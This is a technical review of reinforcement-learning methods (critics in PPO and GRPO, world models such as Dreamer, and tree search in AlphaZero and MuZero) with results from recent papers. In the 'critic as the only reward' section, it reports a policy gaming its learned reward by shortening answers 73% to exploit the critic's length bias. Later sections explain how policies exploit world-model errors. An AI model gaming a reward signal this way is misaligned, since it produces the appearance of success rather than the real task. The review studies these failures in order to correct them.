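Bootstrapping seems to have contributed little to PPO's success. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline to subtract from the return, scored almost exactly the same as PPO with light bootstrapping. A value function was useful without TD learning, as with the very deep contrastive networks.

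On the terminal tasks, with 512 attempts per update, the better version of PPO scored 38.8% on average and GRPO scored 32.9%. With 2,048 attempts per update, all versions scored about 39%, so the better version of PPO reached nearly the same score with a quarter of the attempts per update.

Whether that saving outweighs the computation the critic needs depends on how much computation each attempt takes. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Training the critic beforehand brought PPO's total to about 140. But at 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. These figures exclude the computers that ran the agents' commands, and a critic saves more when those commands need more computation. Generating attempts already took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on the terminal tasks. *PEARL* (2026) reports that gathering attempts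 took 81.8% of a software-repair agent's running time, even with four times as many processors gathering attempts as training on them.

The terminal results are the most relevant to long tasks, but they come from one training run per configuration and a model with only four billion parameters. In those runs, the critic could also see the grading tests, which the policy could not. Hiding the equivalent information from the critic made little difference in mathematics, but Wei and colleagues didn't repeat that check on terminal tasks.

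### Better critics for long tasks

In GRPO, a group of attempts can't enter training until the slowest one has finished. When attempts take very different amounts of time, the policy may have changed several times by then. Hou and colleagues therefore make one attempt per prompt and use a critic to judge it. They update the critic twice for every policy update and freeze its attention layers because these had made it unstable. This method was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so a critic can be practical at large scale.

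Ordinary critics may still be poor at judging single actions. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested this by returning an agent to the same point, trying several actions and continuing from each one several times. Far from the end of a task, PPO's critic picked the better of two actions only slightly more often than chance. They added a second output that estimates the probability that the task will succeed. If an action raises that estimate from 40% to 55%, it gets a credit of 0.15 plus a share of later changes in the estimate. The method gives these credits less weight when the estimates have been unreliable.

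In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that in a typical attempt by a search agent, about 90% of the variation in a critic's estimates was between turns (each a whole search query or tool call) and 10% was within them. Their method first assigns credit to each turn, then divides it among the turn's tokens. *CAPO* (2026) also assigns credit to whole actions.

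These are success rates in percent from the three comparisons:

| Task | GRPO | Ordinary PPO | Improved critic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation Bench, 4B model | 4.3 | 11.7 | 13.3 | Ren and colleagues |
| GAIA research questions, 4B model | 33.9 | 31.7 | 39.5 | Ren and colleagues |
| AppWorld, 8B model | 31.7 | 26.7 | 49.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| ScienceWorld, 7B model | 49.1 | 24.0 | 66.5 | Liu and colleagues |
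| SWE-Bench Verified, 30B model | 27.0 | not reported | 29.8 | Hou and colleagues |

Ordinary PPO does worse than GRPO on three of the four tasks that include it, so adding a critic doesn't guarantee better results on long tasks. The improved critics do better every time, but this doesn't prove that long tasks need a critic. On AppWorld, a critic-free method called SeeUPO scored 50.4%, slightly more than the improved critic. Liu and colleagues found that their method still scored 39.9% on AppWorld without the success prediction, far above ordinary PPO, so part of its gain came from something else. Hou and colleagues used only 128 attempts per update, few enough that Wei and colleagues would expect a critic to do well.

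*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the trouble with critics to design choices, such as letting them predict values outside the possible range of rewards. With these corrected, training with a critic and one attempt per prompt matched or beat group-based training on models of up to 30 billion parameters. The tests covered only mathematics and answers graded against a rubric, and the comparison didn't account for the critic's extra computation.

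### A critic as the only reward

A good enough critic might replace the reward. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on about 560,000 mathematics attempts that a program had marked right or wrong. They then froze the critic and trained a policy with its judgements as the only reward. After 300 steps, the policy averaged 41.1% over four test sets, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with the correct marks. Both policies started from 40.0%, so neither improved much, and the similar scores are weak evidence that the two rewards are equally good.

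The policy also exploited a flaw in the critic, which gave longer attempts lower scores than shorter ones at the same problem with the same outcome. When the critic's raw score was the reward, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. Li and colleagues prevented this by correcting the score for length and converting it to pass or fail, so that pushing it further above the threshold did not increase the reward.

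The frozen critic's main benefit is that it can score unfinished attempts. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the attempts were unfinished, yet the policy did about as well as one trained on correct marks under the same limit and used 19% fewer GPU-hours. A limit of 1,024 tokens was too low. The policy's success rate on its training problems rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy on validation problems fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

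### Learning without a critic or a world model

The argument for this route assumes that general methods can learn value functions, policies and world models. A language model trained with GRPO learns a policy during reinforcement learning, but no value function or separate world model. If it gets better at mathematics or programming, that shows that policies can improve with more computation and experience, but not that value functions and world models can be learned at the same scale, or that agents need them.

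However, GRPO has to attempt the same task several times from the same starting point, which limits its use for the agents Silver and Sutton describe. Repeated attempts are easy with a mathematics problem or a computer that can be reset, but a health assistant can't repeat the same month with the same person. Hou and colleagues tried replacing the critic with something simpler, the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt. This worked fairly well but clearly less well than the critic, and it still requires prompts to recur. An agent that never meets the same situation twice has to base its expectations on similar situations, and a learned value function is the standard way to do that.

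## World models

A world model predicts how the environment will respond to an action, which a value function or a policy does not do. An agent can use these predictions to practise without acting in the real environment. But if the model is wrong, the agent learns behaviour that fails there.

### What counts as a world model

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define a world model as a learned system that estimates

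p(next state, next observation, reward | state, action)

A world model gives the probability of each possible next state, observation and reward, given the current state and the agent's action. If the agent sees only part of its situation, the model also has to infer the state from earlier observations and actions. Outside reinforcement learning, many writers use the term more loosely, for any general-purpose simulator.

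A plain video generator doesn't take actions as input. If we trained one on film of the coin-flipping agent in the corridor, it would learn that an agent in B appears next in A half the time and in C half the time. This is correct for the film, but the generator wouldn't learn which move leads to C. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that predictors without actions average over the behaviour in their training data. One remedy is to train a second model, on a smaller dataset with recorded actions, to infer which action would produce a predicted change, but the agent may have no action that produces it.

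Video can also change smoothly from frame to frame while the world it shows is inconsistent, a distinction Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. If a camera turns away from three cups and only two are there when it turns back, every frame may look perfect, but an agent that needs the third cup can't rely on the prediction.

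A hand-written simulator, such as the rules in a chess program, predicts the results of actions, often perfectly, but someone has to know the rules to write it. An agent can learn a world model even of an environment that nobody knows how to describe.

A policy can contain knowledge about the world without being a world model. One that always moves right reflects where the exit is, but it can't be used to predict where moving left would lead. Language models are harder to classify. Zhu notes that text describes many actions and their consequences, so a network that predicts text may learn about them implicitly, but this doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or long sequences of events.

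| | Comes from data | Predicts the result of a chosen action | Generates future steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | yes | yes | yes |
| Video generator without actions | yes | no | yes |
| Hand-written simulator | no | yes | yes |
| Knowledge implicit in a policy | yes | not directly | no |

### Dyna

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, trace the idea of training on a learned model's predictions back to Dyna, a design that Sutton published in 1990. A Dyna agent repeats four steps:

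1. It takes an action and observes the result.
2. It updates its value estimates from that real step.
3. It updates its world model from the same step.
4. It picks situations it has met before, uses the model to predict what would follow, and updates its values from those predictions, as many times as it can afford.

In the corridor, with all values at 0 and a learning rate of 1, one real trip from A to the exit corrects only the value of C. The model now contains all three moves to the right. An imagined step from B sets B's value to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and then one from A sets A's value to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent therefore needs three real steps instead of nine.

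The agent with a replay buffer saved the same six steps. When the model is a small table, the two methods do almost the same thing, because the model can only repeat moves the agent has recorded. A neural network can also predict the results of moves the agent has never made, and it can generate whole trips that follow the current policy instead of an old one. This makes a world model more useful than a replay buffer, but it also means the agent can learn from predictions of things that could never happen.

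### Learning inside the model

Dreamer relies on imagined experience far more heavily than Dyna. Its actor learns entirely from imagined trajectories, and its critic mostly does. As *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* describes the third version, DreamerV3, training works like this:

1. An encoder compresses each observation, such as an image, into a short code. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, combines the codes and actions so far into a state.
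2. From this state and the next action, the model predicts the next code without seeing the next image. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues.
3. Starting from a stored real situation, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the next state, the actor picks another action, and so on for 16 steps. The model doesn't have to draw any images along the way.
4. The critic learns to predict the returns of these imagined trajectories, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to higher returns.

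The return at each imagined step is

R = r + γ[(1 − λ)V(s′) + λR′]

where R′ is the same quantity one step later, and λ sets how far to rely on imagined rewards instead of the critic, as in generalized advantage estimation. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate replaces R′. This matters a lot because γ is 0.997, so the agent plans as if the episode will last about 333 steps, while the rollout covers only 16. The actor then uses R − V(s) as its estimate of the advantage.

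If the encoder gave every image the same code, the next code would be easy to predict but would contain no information about the image. Dreamer prevents this partly by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from the state. It also stops training the codes to be predictable once they are predictable enough.

Dreamer's performance depends mostly on reconstructing what the agent sees. When the researchers stopped reconstruction from shaping the codes, performance on a set of 14 tasks fell much further than when they stopped rewards and values from shaping them. MuZero, by contrast, learns its model mainly from rewards, values and policies. The Dreamer result supports LeCun's view that an agent learns more from predicting what it sees than from reward, although in Dreamer the agent's own actions produce what it sees.

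### How small errors grow

Every imagined step starts from the previous prediction, so errors carry over. Suppose that each prediction adds a new error of 0.01, and that existing errors are multiplied by a factor L at every step. After n steps the total error is

0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

| Growth factor L | After 1 step | After 16 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
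| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 455 |

The factor is below 1 for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, which ends up in the same place wherever it starts, and above 1 for a pole balanced on its end, where a tiny error in the angle grows as the pole falls. In the last row, the model is as accurate at one step as in the other rows, but its prediction for step 50 is useless.

Short rollouts limit the effect of model errors, and the critic estimates the return after the rollout ends. But this moves part of the problem to the critic, whose own errors can build up through bootstrapping.

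Timor and colleagues, who include LeCun, worked out how much these errors can distort the return. For a given policy, the gap between its return in the model and in the real environment is at most

e_r / (1 − γ) + e_d × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here e_r is the model's largest error in predicting a reward and e_d is its largest error in predicting the next state. L_f, L_r and L_π measure how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action can respond to a small change in their inputs. The growth factor is L_f(1 + L_π), because an error in the predicted state also changes the policy's action. The formula applies only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1.

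With γ = 0.9, L_r = L_π = 1 and L_f = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the rewards can change the return by up to 0.1, and an error of 0.01 in the next state can change it by up to 1.8. If L_f is 0.25, the second figure falls to about 0.33. A model whose representation keeps small differences small is therefore more useful than its one-step accuracy suggests. In 525 simulated test cases, the gap never exceeded the limit given by the formula, but that limit was typically about 65 times too high.

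### How a policy exploits the model

The formula depends on the largest error anywhere, which nobody can measure in a realistic environment. Researchers usually measure the average error on recorded data, but a policy in training can move from the recorded situations to others where the model is much less accurate.

Suppose the corridor agent has never moved left from A, and its model wrongly predicts that doing so leads straight to C. The model's other five entries are correct.

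| Plan from A | Return in the model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving right | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Move left | 0.9 | 0 |

Training in the model raises the imagined return from 0.81 to 0.9 and lowers the real one from 0.81 to 0, because the agent walks into the wall forever. The model correctly predicted every move the agent had recorded, so testing it on those data would not have revealed the error.

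Errors that make a move look worse than it is do less harm. If the model had wrongly predicted a penalty for moving left from A, the policy would have avoided that move. Training favors the errors that make a plan look better than it is, and more imagined practice finds more of them, just as more training finds more exploits in a reward function.

A Dyna agent would soon recover, because it would move left, find itself still in A and correct the model. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings never gets that correction, so its designers have to keep it away from the model's mistakes in some other way.

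### DreamerV3 and its fixed settings

DreamerV3 appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2025. Its main achievement was to work with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight groups. Earlier agents usually needed an expert to retune them for each new kind of task.

Much of the difficulty comes from scale, since one game may give rewards of 1 and another rewards of 1,000. Dreamer compresses large numbers with a logarithm, so that 1,000 becomes about 6.9 and 1 becomes about 0.7. Its critic predicts probabilities for a set of bins, like the classifiers of Farebrother and colleagues. Dreamer's bins are spaced further apart for larger returns, so they cover both very small and very large ones. Dreamer also scales down large returns before training the actor, but leaves small ones unchanged because magnifying them would also magnify noise.

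With these settings, Dreamer beat a well-tuned version of PPO in every group of tasks. On 57 Atari games, it also beat MuZero while using a fraction of the computation. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes, it did better after 100 million frames than two earlier agents did after a billion steps, although those agents were not designed to use data efficiently.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* calls larger models a predictable way to improve performance. The evidence comes from tests of six model sizes, spanning a 33-fold range, on a simplified survival game called Crafter and one of the maze tasks. Scores rose steadily with model size, and more training updates per step also helped, but nobody used the small models to forecast the scores of the large ones.

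The best-known test was Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, an agent has to obtain 12 items in sequence, including a wooden pickaxe and then a stone one, and it receives a reward only when it obtains a new item. Without human examples, every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. None of the other algorithms in the comparison found any. Each DreamerV3 agent trained for nine days on one GPU.

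The task was somewhat easier than ordinary Minecraft. The agent saw a list of what it was carrying, could craft an item with a single command, and didn't have to hold down a key to break a block. Finding a diamond at some point in training is also much easier than finding one in most games. As with AlphaZero, the method was general, but a separate agent was trained for each task.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

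In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested whether Dreamer 4 could learn to get diamonds without acting in the game during training. Such a method would be useful for robots, which can cause damage while learning. Dreamer 4 could see only the screen and had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond.

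The agent learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid contractors, with a record of every action and of events such as crafting a tool. Its network has 2 billion parameters, of which 400 million compress the video and 1.6 billion predict what happens next. Training had three stages:

1. The network learned to predict the video from the actions.
2. It learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron.
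3. The policy improved by reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories, with a critic trained by TD learning. The world model stayed fixed.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 games of 60 minutes, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had got a diamond. A fixed list of prompts helped with its long-term plan by telling it which task to attempt next.

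The earlier agent VPT, from OpenAI, had used the same contractor recordings to label 270,000 hours of YouTube video with actions. When it learned only by imitation, it made sticks in 53% of games and rarely got further. Dreamer 4 did far better with about 100 times less data. That figure compares only the recordings, though, and the older agents that played the game themselves also found diamonds:

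| Agent | Human play | Its own play | Controls | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | none | 1,400 hours | simplified | yes |
| VPT, imitation only | 272,500 hours | none | mouse and keyboard | no |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 272,500 hours | 194,000 hours | mouse and keyboard | yes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours | none | mouse and keyboard | yes, in 0.7% of games |

Learning to predict the game's video also taught Dreamer 4's network things that were useful for playing. For comparison, another agent started from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on far more images and text, and learned to imitate the same players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An imitator that started from Dreamer 4's world model did better than that, even before any reinforcement learning. Imagination training then raised success rates further, most of all for the hardest items, and made the agent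 faster.

#### Keeping the policy close to the data

Dreamer 4 can't check its plans against the real game, so several features of its training limit the harm from errors in the model. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the one that imitates the players. Imagined trajectories start from recorded situations. The part of the network that predicts the future learns from a representative sample of play, because a sample of mostly successful play would make its predictions too optimistic. This part also doesn't receive the agent's task as input, so it can't learn to predict success merely because the agent is attempting that task.

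The team also had to stop errors from building up in the generated video. They started with a standard video model that needed 64 passes through the network for each frame and produced less than one frame per second. Reducing this to four passes made it about 11 times faster but nearly tripled its error on a standard measure of video quality, from 306 to 875. Training the network to take large steps brought the error back to 329. Training it to predict each clean frame directly, instead of the direction from noise to the frame, helped much more, probably because it avoided small errors that accumulate. The final version had an error of 57 and ran at 21 frames per second on one GPU, slightly faster than the game itself.

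To test whether Dreamer 4's world model followed a player's actions, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and succeeded at 14. Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model, allowed five. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure the player had not built. It had learned what usually comes next in recordings of people building things, rather than the effects of the player's actions. Genie 3, which generates worlds for people to explore, could not be tested this way because it accepts only camera movements and a single "interact" button.

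Dreamer 4's model has clear weaknesses too. Its context covers only 9.6 seconds of play, but the agent needs half an hour to reach a diamond, so the simulation it practises in keeps almost no record of what it has done. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes change for no reason.

#### What the recordings supplied

Recordings without actions were nearly enough to train the world model. When the team supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, one measure of image accuracy showed 85% of the benefit of having all the actions, and another showed 100%. In another test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape. The model still gained about 76% to 80% of the benefit in two other regions that look quite different, for which it had only video. If this holds for real video, a robot could learn a lot about the world from the internet and need only a little experience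 of its own to connect that knowledge to its motors.

Dreamer 4 learned from thousands of hours of video of people who played well enough to show what matters in the game, whereas DreamerV3 had to discover for itself that iron makes better pickaxes. Dreamer 4 is therefore closer to pretraining on human data than to the agents Silver and Sutton describe. It shows that imagined practice can improve on human examples, but not that an agent could discover the same things without them.

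### When larger world models get worse

The Dreamer results suggest that larger models help, but a small data set can reverse this. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 recorded steps for each, or about two hours of play. Separate models for each game had from 2 to 96 layers and from about 6 million to 300 million parameters. Kim measured how well each model predicted steps that it had not trained on:

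| Effect of a larger model | Games | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions improve | 12 | Assault |
| Predictions get worse | 6 | Amidar |
| They get worse, then improve | 2 | Pong |
| Hardly any effect | 6 | Freeway |

In games like Amidar, larger models memorised the training data almost perfectly but did worse on new steps, which is ordinary overfitting. Pong shows double descent, in which models just large enough to memorise their data do badly and much larger ones do well again.

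Kim then trained models with up to about 1.2 billion parameters, each on all 26 games together. Once these models were large enough to fit their training data, further increases in size improved predictions or left them unchanged in every game, including Amidar and Pong. Variety in the data seems to have prevented the overfitting, which is encouraging for using one large model for many tasks. However, a joint model still predicted each game less accurately than a single-game model of the same depth.

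Better predictions produced better players. Kim trained policies with PPO entirely inside the best single-game models, then tested them in the real games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 1, the median score across games was 0.770 and the mean was 0.749. In three of the four games where Kim compared a well-chosen model size with a poorly chosen one, the well-chosen size led to clearly higher scores. Kim did not use the joint models to train these policies, so the steady gains from joint training were shown only for prediction.

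The training data also came from the expert, a PPO agent that had already trained for hundreds of millions of steps in the real games. In the recordings, its moves were random at first, but only 40% were random after 1,000 steps and 20% after 10,000, so most of the data shows skilled play. A beginner with two hours to explore would never see the later levels of some games. The score of 0.770 therefore measures how much of an expert's skill a policy can recover from a world model, not how quickly an agent could learn the games from scratch.

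### More data for the model

Extra data may improve the model's predictions of rewards much faster than its predictions of states. In a small artificial environment, Timor and colleagues found that the error in predicted rewards fell in proportion to N^(−0.96), where N is the number of training examples, and the error in predicted states in proportion to N^(−0.11). Ten times as much data would cut the reward error by 89% but the state error by only 22%. Halving the state error would take about 550 times as much data. Some difference is natural because a state consists of many numbers and a reward is only one. The exponents would change with the environment and the network.

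Predicting rewards can still be the weak point when rewards are rare. In Kim's experiment, policies tended to score higher in games where a separate network predicted rewards more accurately, although the correlation was moderate (0.41).

The kind of mistakes the reward predictor makes also matters. Timor and colleagues proved that random errors that average out to 0 make policy gradients noisier without biasing them, so an agent can compensate with more imagined trajectories. But if the predictor always gives 0.2 too much for standing near a diamond, a million more trajectories will only teach the policy more precisely to stand there. Correcting a consistent error like this takes better data or a better model.

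### Must a general agent have a world model?

Agents trained by PPO or GRPO do well without a separate world model. However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, such agents cannot become general without learning how the world works.

Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made of up to n smaller goals in sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, anyone who can observe what the agent does for different goals can work out P with an error of at most

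√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. A more capable agent therefore has to contain a more accurate model. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001 and n is 501, the error can be as large as about 0.002, twice the probability, so the agent might know nothing about that event.

#### How to read a model from behaviour

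The proof works by offering the agent choices and observing what it picks, much as one could infer the odds a gambler assigns from the bets the gambler accepts. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time. The agent must push the door ten times, and can choose to succeed either by having it open at most r times or by having it open more than r times. Its actions reveal which it chose.

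| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most r |

A perfect agent switches at r = 7, which shows that the door opens between about 64% and 73% of the time. With 100 pushes it would switch at 70, which narrows the range to 69–70%. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is rougher. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a complete world model.

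The argument depends on goals with several steps. An agent that optimizes only for the next moment needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices reveal no useful information about the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity (2026)* extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model.

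#### A model without a separate part

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that an agent can't be general in such an environment without the information in a world model. It doesn't mean that the agent needs a separate network to predict the next state, or that it must plan. The procedure would recover an accurate world model even from an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history, although looking up an action involves no prediction. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses it.

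The theorem weakens one argument for model-free methods, that they avoid the difficulty of modelling a complicated world. A model-free agent has to learn the same information in another way. Only experiments can show which way takes less experience, and the results from Dreamer suggest that explicit prediction often does. The theorem also assumes an agent that is already general, so it gives no reason to expect that more memory, computation or experience will produce one.

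Predicting the world may be most useful for training the policy. LeCun's point that reward carries little information also applies to actions. A robot arm's action may consist of only seven numbers, while each camera image contains hundreds of thousands. Zhu describes a robot system called Fast-WAM that learns to predict both future video and actions but generates no video when it acts. It performs about as well as systems that generate both.

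## Planning and search

Fast-WAM skips prediction when it acts, but in board games, looking ahead before each move greatly improves play. A policy and a value function alone give only a quick estimate. In chess, a value network might rate a position highly even though the opponent can win the queen in two moves. If the program plays out those two moves in a model and applies the same network to the resulting position, the rating falls because the queen is gone. Extra computation before a move can therefore lead to a better choice without any change to the network.

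The difficulty is deciding which moves to look at. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about two trillion ways to play the next eight.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero chooses what to examine by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Its network takes a position and gives each move a probability P, which is the policy, and the whole position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search then repeats three steps, which together make one simulation:

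1. Starting from the current position, it follows the move with the highest score at each turn until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once.
3. It goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move on it and includes the new value in each move's average, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

The score of a move is

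Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Q is larger for moves that have turned out well, while the other term gives a boost to moves that the policy rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. This boost shrinks as n grows.

Suppose that c is 1 and that the search has made 16 visits, 12 to a knight move and 4 to a bishop move:

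| Move | P | n | Q | Other term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.7 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 4/13 ≈ 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Bishop | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.24 | 0.54 |

The search tries the bishop move next, although the policy gives the knight move a higher probability. If the new position is terrible, with a value of −0.9, the bishop's average falls to 0.06 and its score to about 0.27, so the following simulation goes back to the knight.

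If the averages instead stay at 0.1 and 0.3 for 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used for each move in training, the bishop gets about 708 visits and the knight 92. The search has raised the preference for the bishop from 30% to 88%. The program chooses its move by these visit counts because a move with few visits may have a high average by luck.

### Learning from the search

That 88% can also serve as a training target. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, played against itself, using search for every move, and stored each position with the search's probabilities π and the final result z. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained its network to minimise

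(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's value estimate, p is its probability for each move, and the sum runs over all moves. (They also added a small penalty on large parameters.) The first part pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the policy towards the search's choices. The next search then starts out favouring the bishop and can spend its simulations on what happens afterwards. It finds still better moves, which become the next targets.

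AlphaGo Zero's value network learns from the final result of each game, as in Monte Carlo learning, rather than from its own later estimates. AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence for value functions but not for TD learning.

If the policy gives a good move a probability near zero, the search may never try it, and training will then never correct the policy. AlphaGo Zero reduces this risk during self-play by replacing a quarter of each move's probability in the current position with random noise.

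### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Its designers gave it the rules, which it needed to simulate moves and score finished games. They also matched the network to the 19 × 19 board and let it use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one. It learned for itself what makes a move good. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and later came to prefer new ones. But it didn't learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, until late in its training.

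After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the programs got these ratings:

| Program | Learned from human games | Searches | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | no | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | yes | yes | 4,858 |
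| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | no | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 points to the same network. Taken literally, that means odds of about 200,000 to one, which are too long to verify by playing matches. Without any lookahead, the network alone (bottom row) was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion using a search running on 176 GPUs. Training on search results had taught the policy much of what AlphaGo Fan had to work out at every move.

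The team also trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. This is some of the clearest evidence that an agent can exceed a limit set by human data by learning from experience, at least in a game.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes between games, and without the trick of rotating the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. That figure is a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating games, and one chip would have needed more than two years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28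 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's network made up for a search almost 900 times slower.

*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. "General" here means that it plays three board games in which both players see everything and nothing happens by chance.

### MuZero

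AlphaZero needs the rules in order to search. MuZero learns a replacement for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide its network into three parts:

- One part turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- Another takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
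- The last gives a policy and a value for any hidden state.

MCTS then works much as before, with hidden states in place of board positions. To train the network, MuZero runs five consecutive actions from a recorded game through the model and compares its predictions with the rewards that followed, the policies that search had produced, and the returns. The hidden states don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen.

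Such a model can be accurate for planning and still describe the world badly. Suppose the corridor also contains a lamp that the agent can switch on and off. The lamp doesn't affect the reward at the exit, so MuZero's model can leave it out and still rank every plan correctly. If the owner later rewards the agent only for leaving in the dark, the model has no information about the lamp to plan with. A model like Dreamer's would probably have included the lamp, so MuZero's is harder to reuse for a new goal.

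A model is "value equivalent" if policies have the same value in the model as in the real environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a mild smoothness condition, that MuZero's training pushes its model towards this property for the policy that collected the data. The proof doesn't cover the other policies that planning has to consider. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies it wasn't trained on, which limits how much search can improve on the current policy.

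The policy's probabilities partly protect the search from errors in the model. In the faulty corridor model, moving left from A appears to be worth 0.9 and moving right 0.81. If the policy gives moving left a probability of 1%, that move's score before any visits is at most 0.01 × √50 ≈ 0.07 in a search of 50 simulations. Moving right scores more than 0.81 once the search has tried it, so the search never tries moving left and never finds the imaginary shortcut. He et al. found the same effect in MuZero, where the policy steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. However, the search can also miss a real shortcut this way.

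#### Results in Go and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with the real rules, even when searches were a hundred times longer than those in training. MuZero set a record across 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of a human tester. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, or roughly ten years of play.

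Search at decision time helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Its Atari scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off, and it played well even when it followed its policy without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari model was less accurate, but many Atari games may also need less lookahead.

Search during training mattered more. When MuZero's training method was replaced with Q-learning on the game Ms. Pac-Man, the agent improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The network size and the amount of training were the same in both cases.

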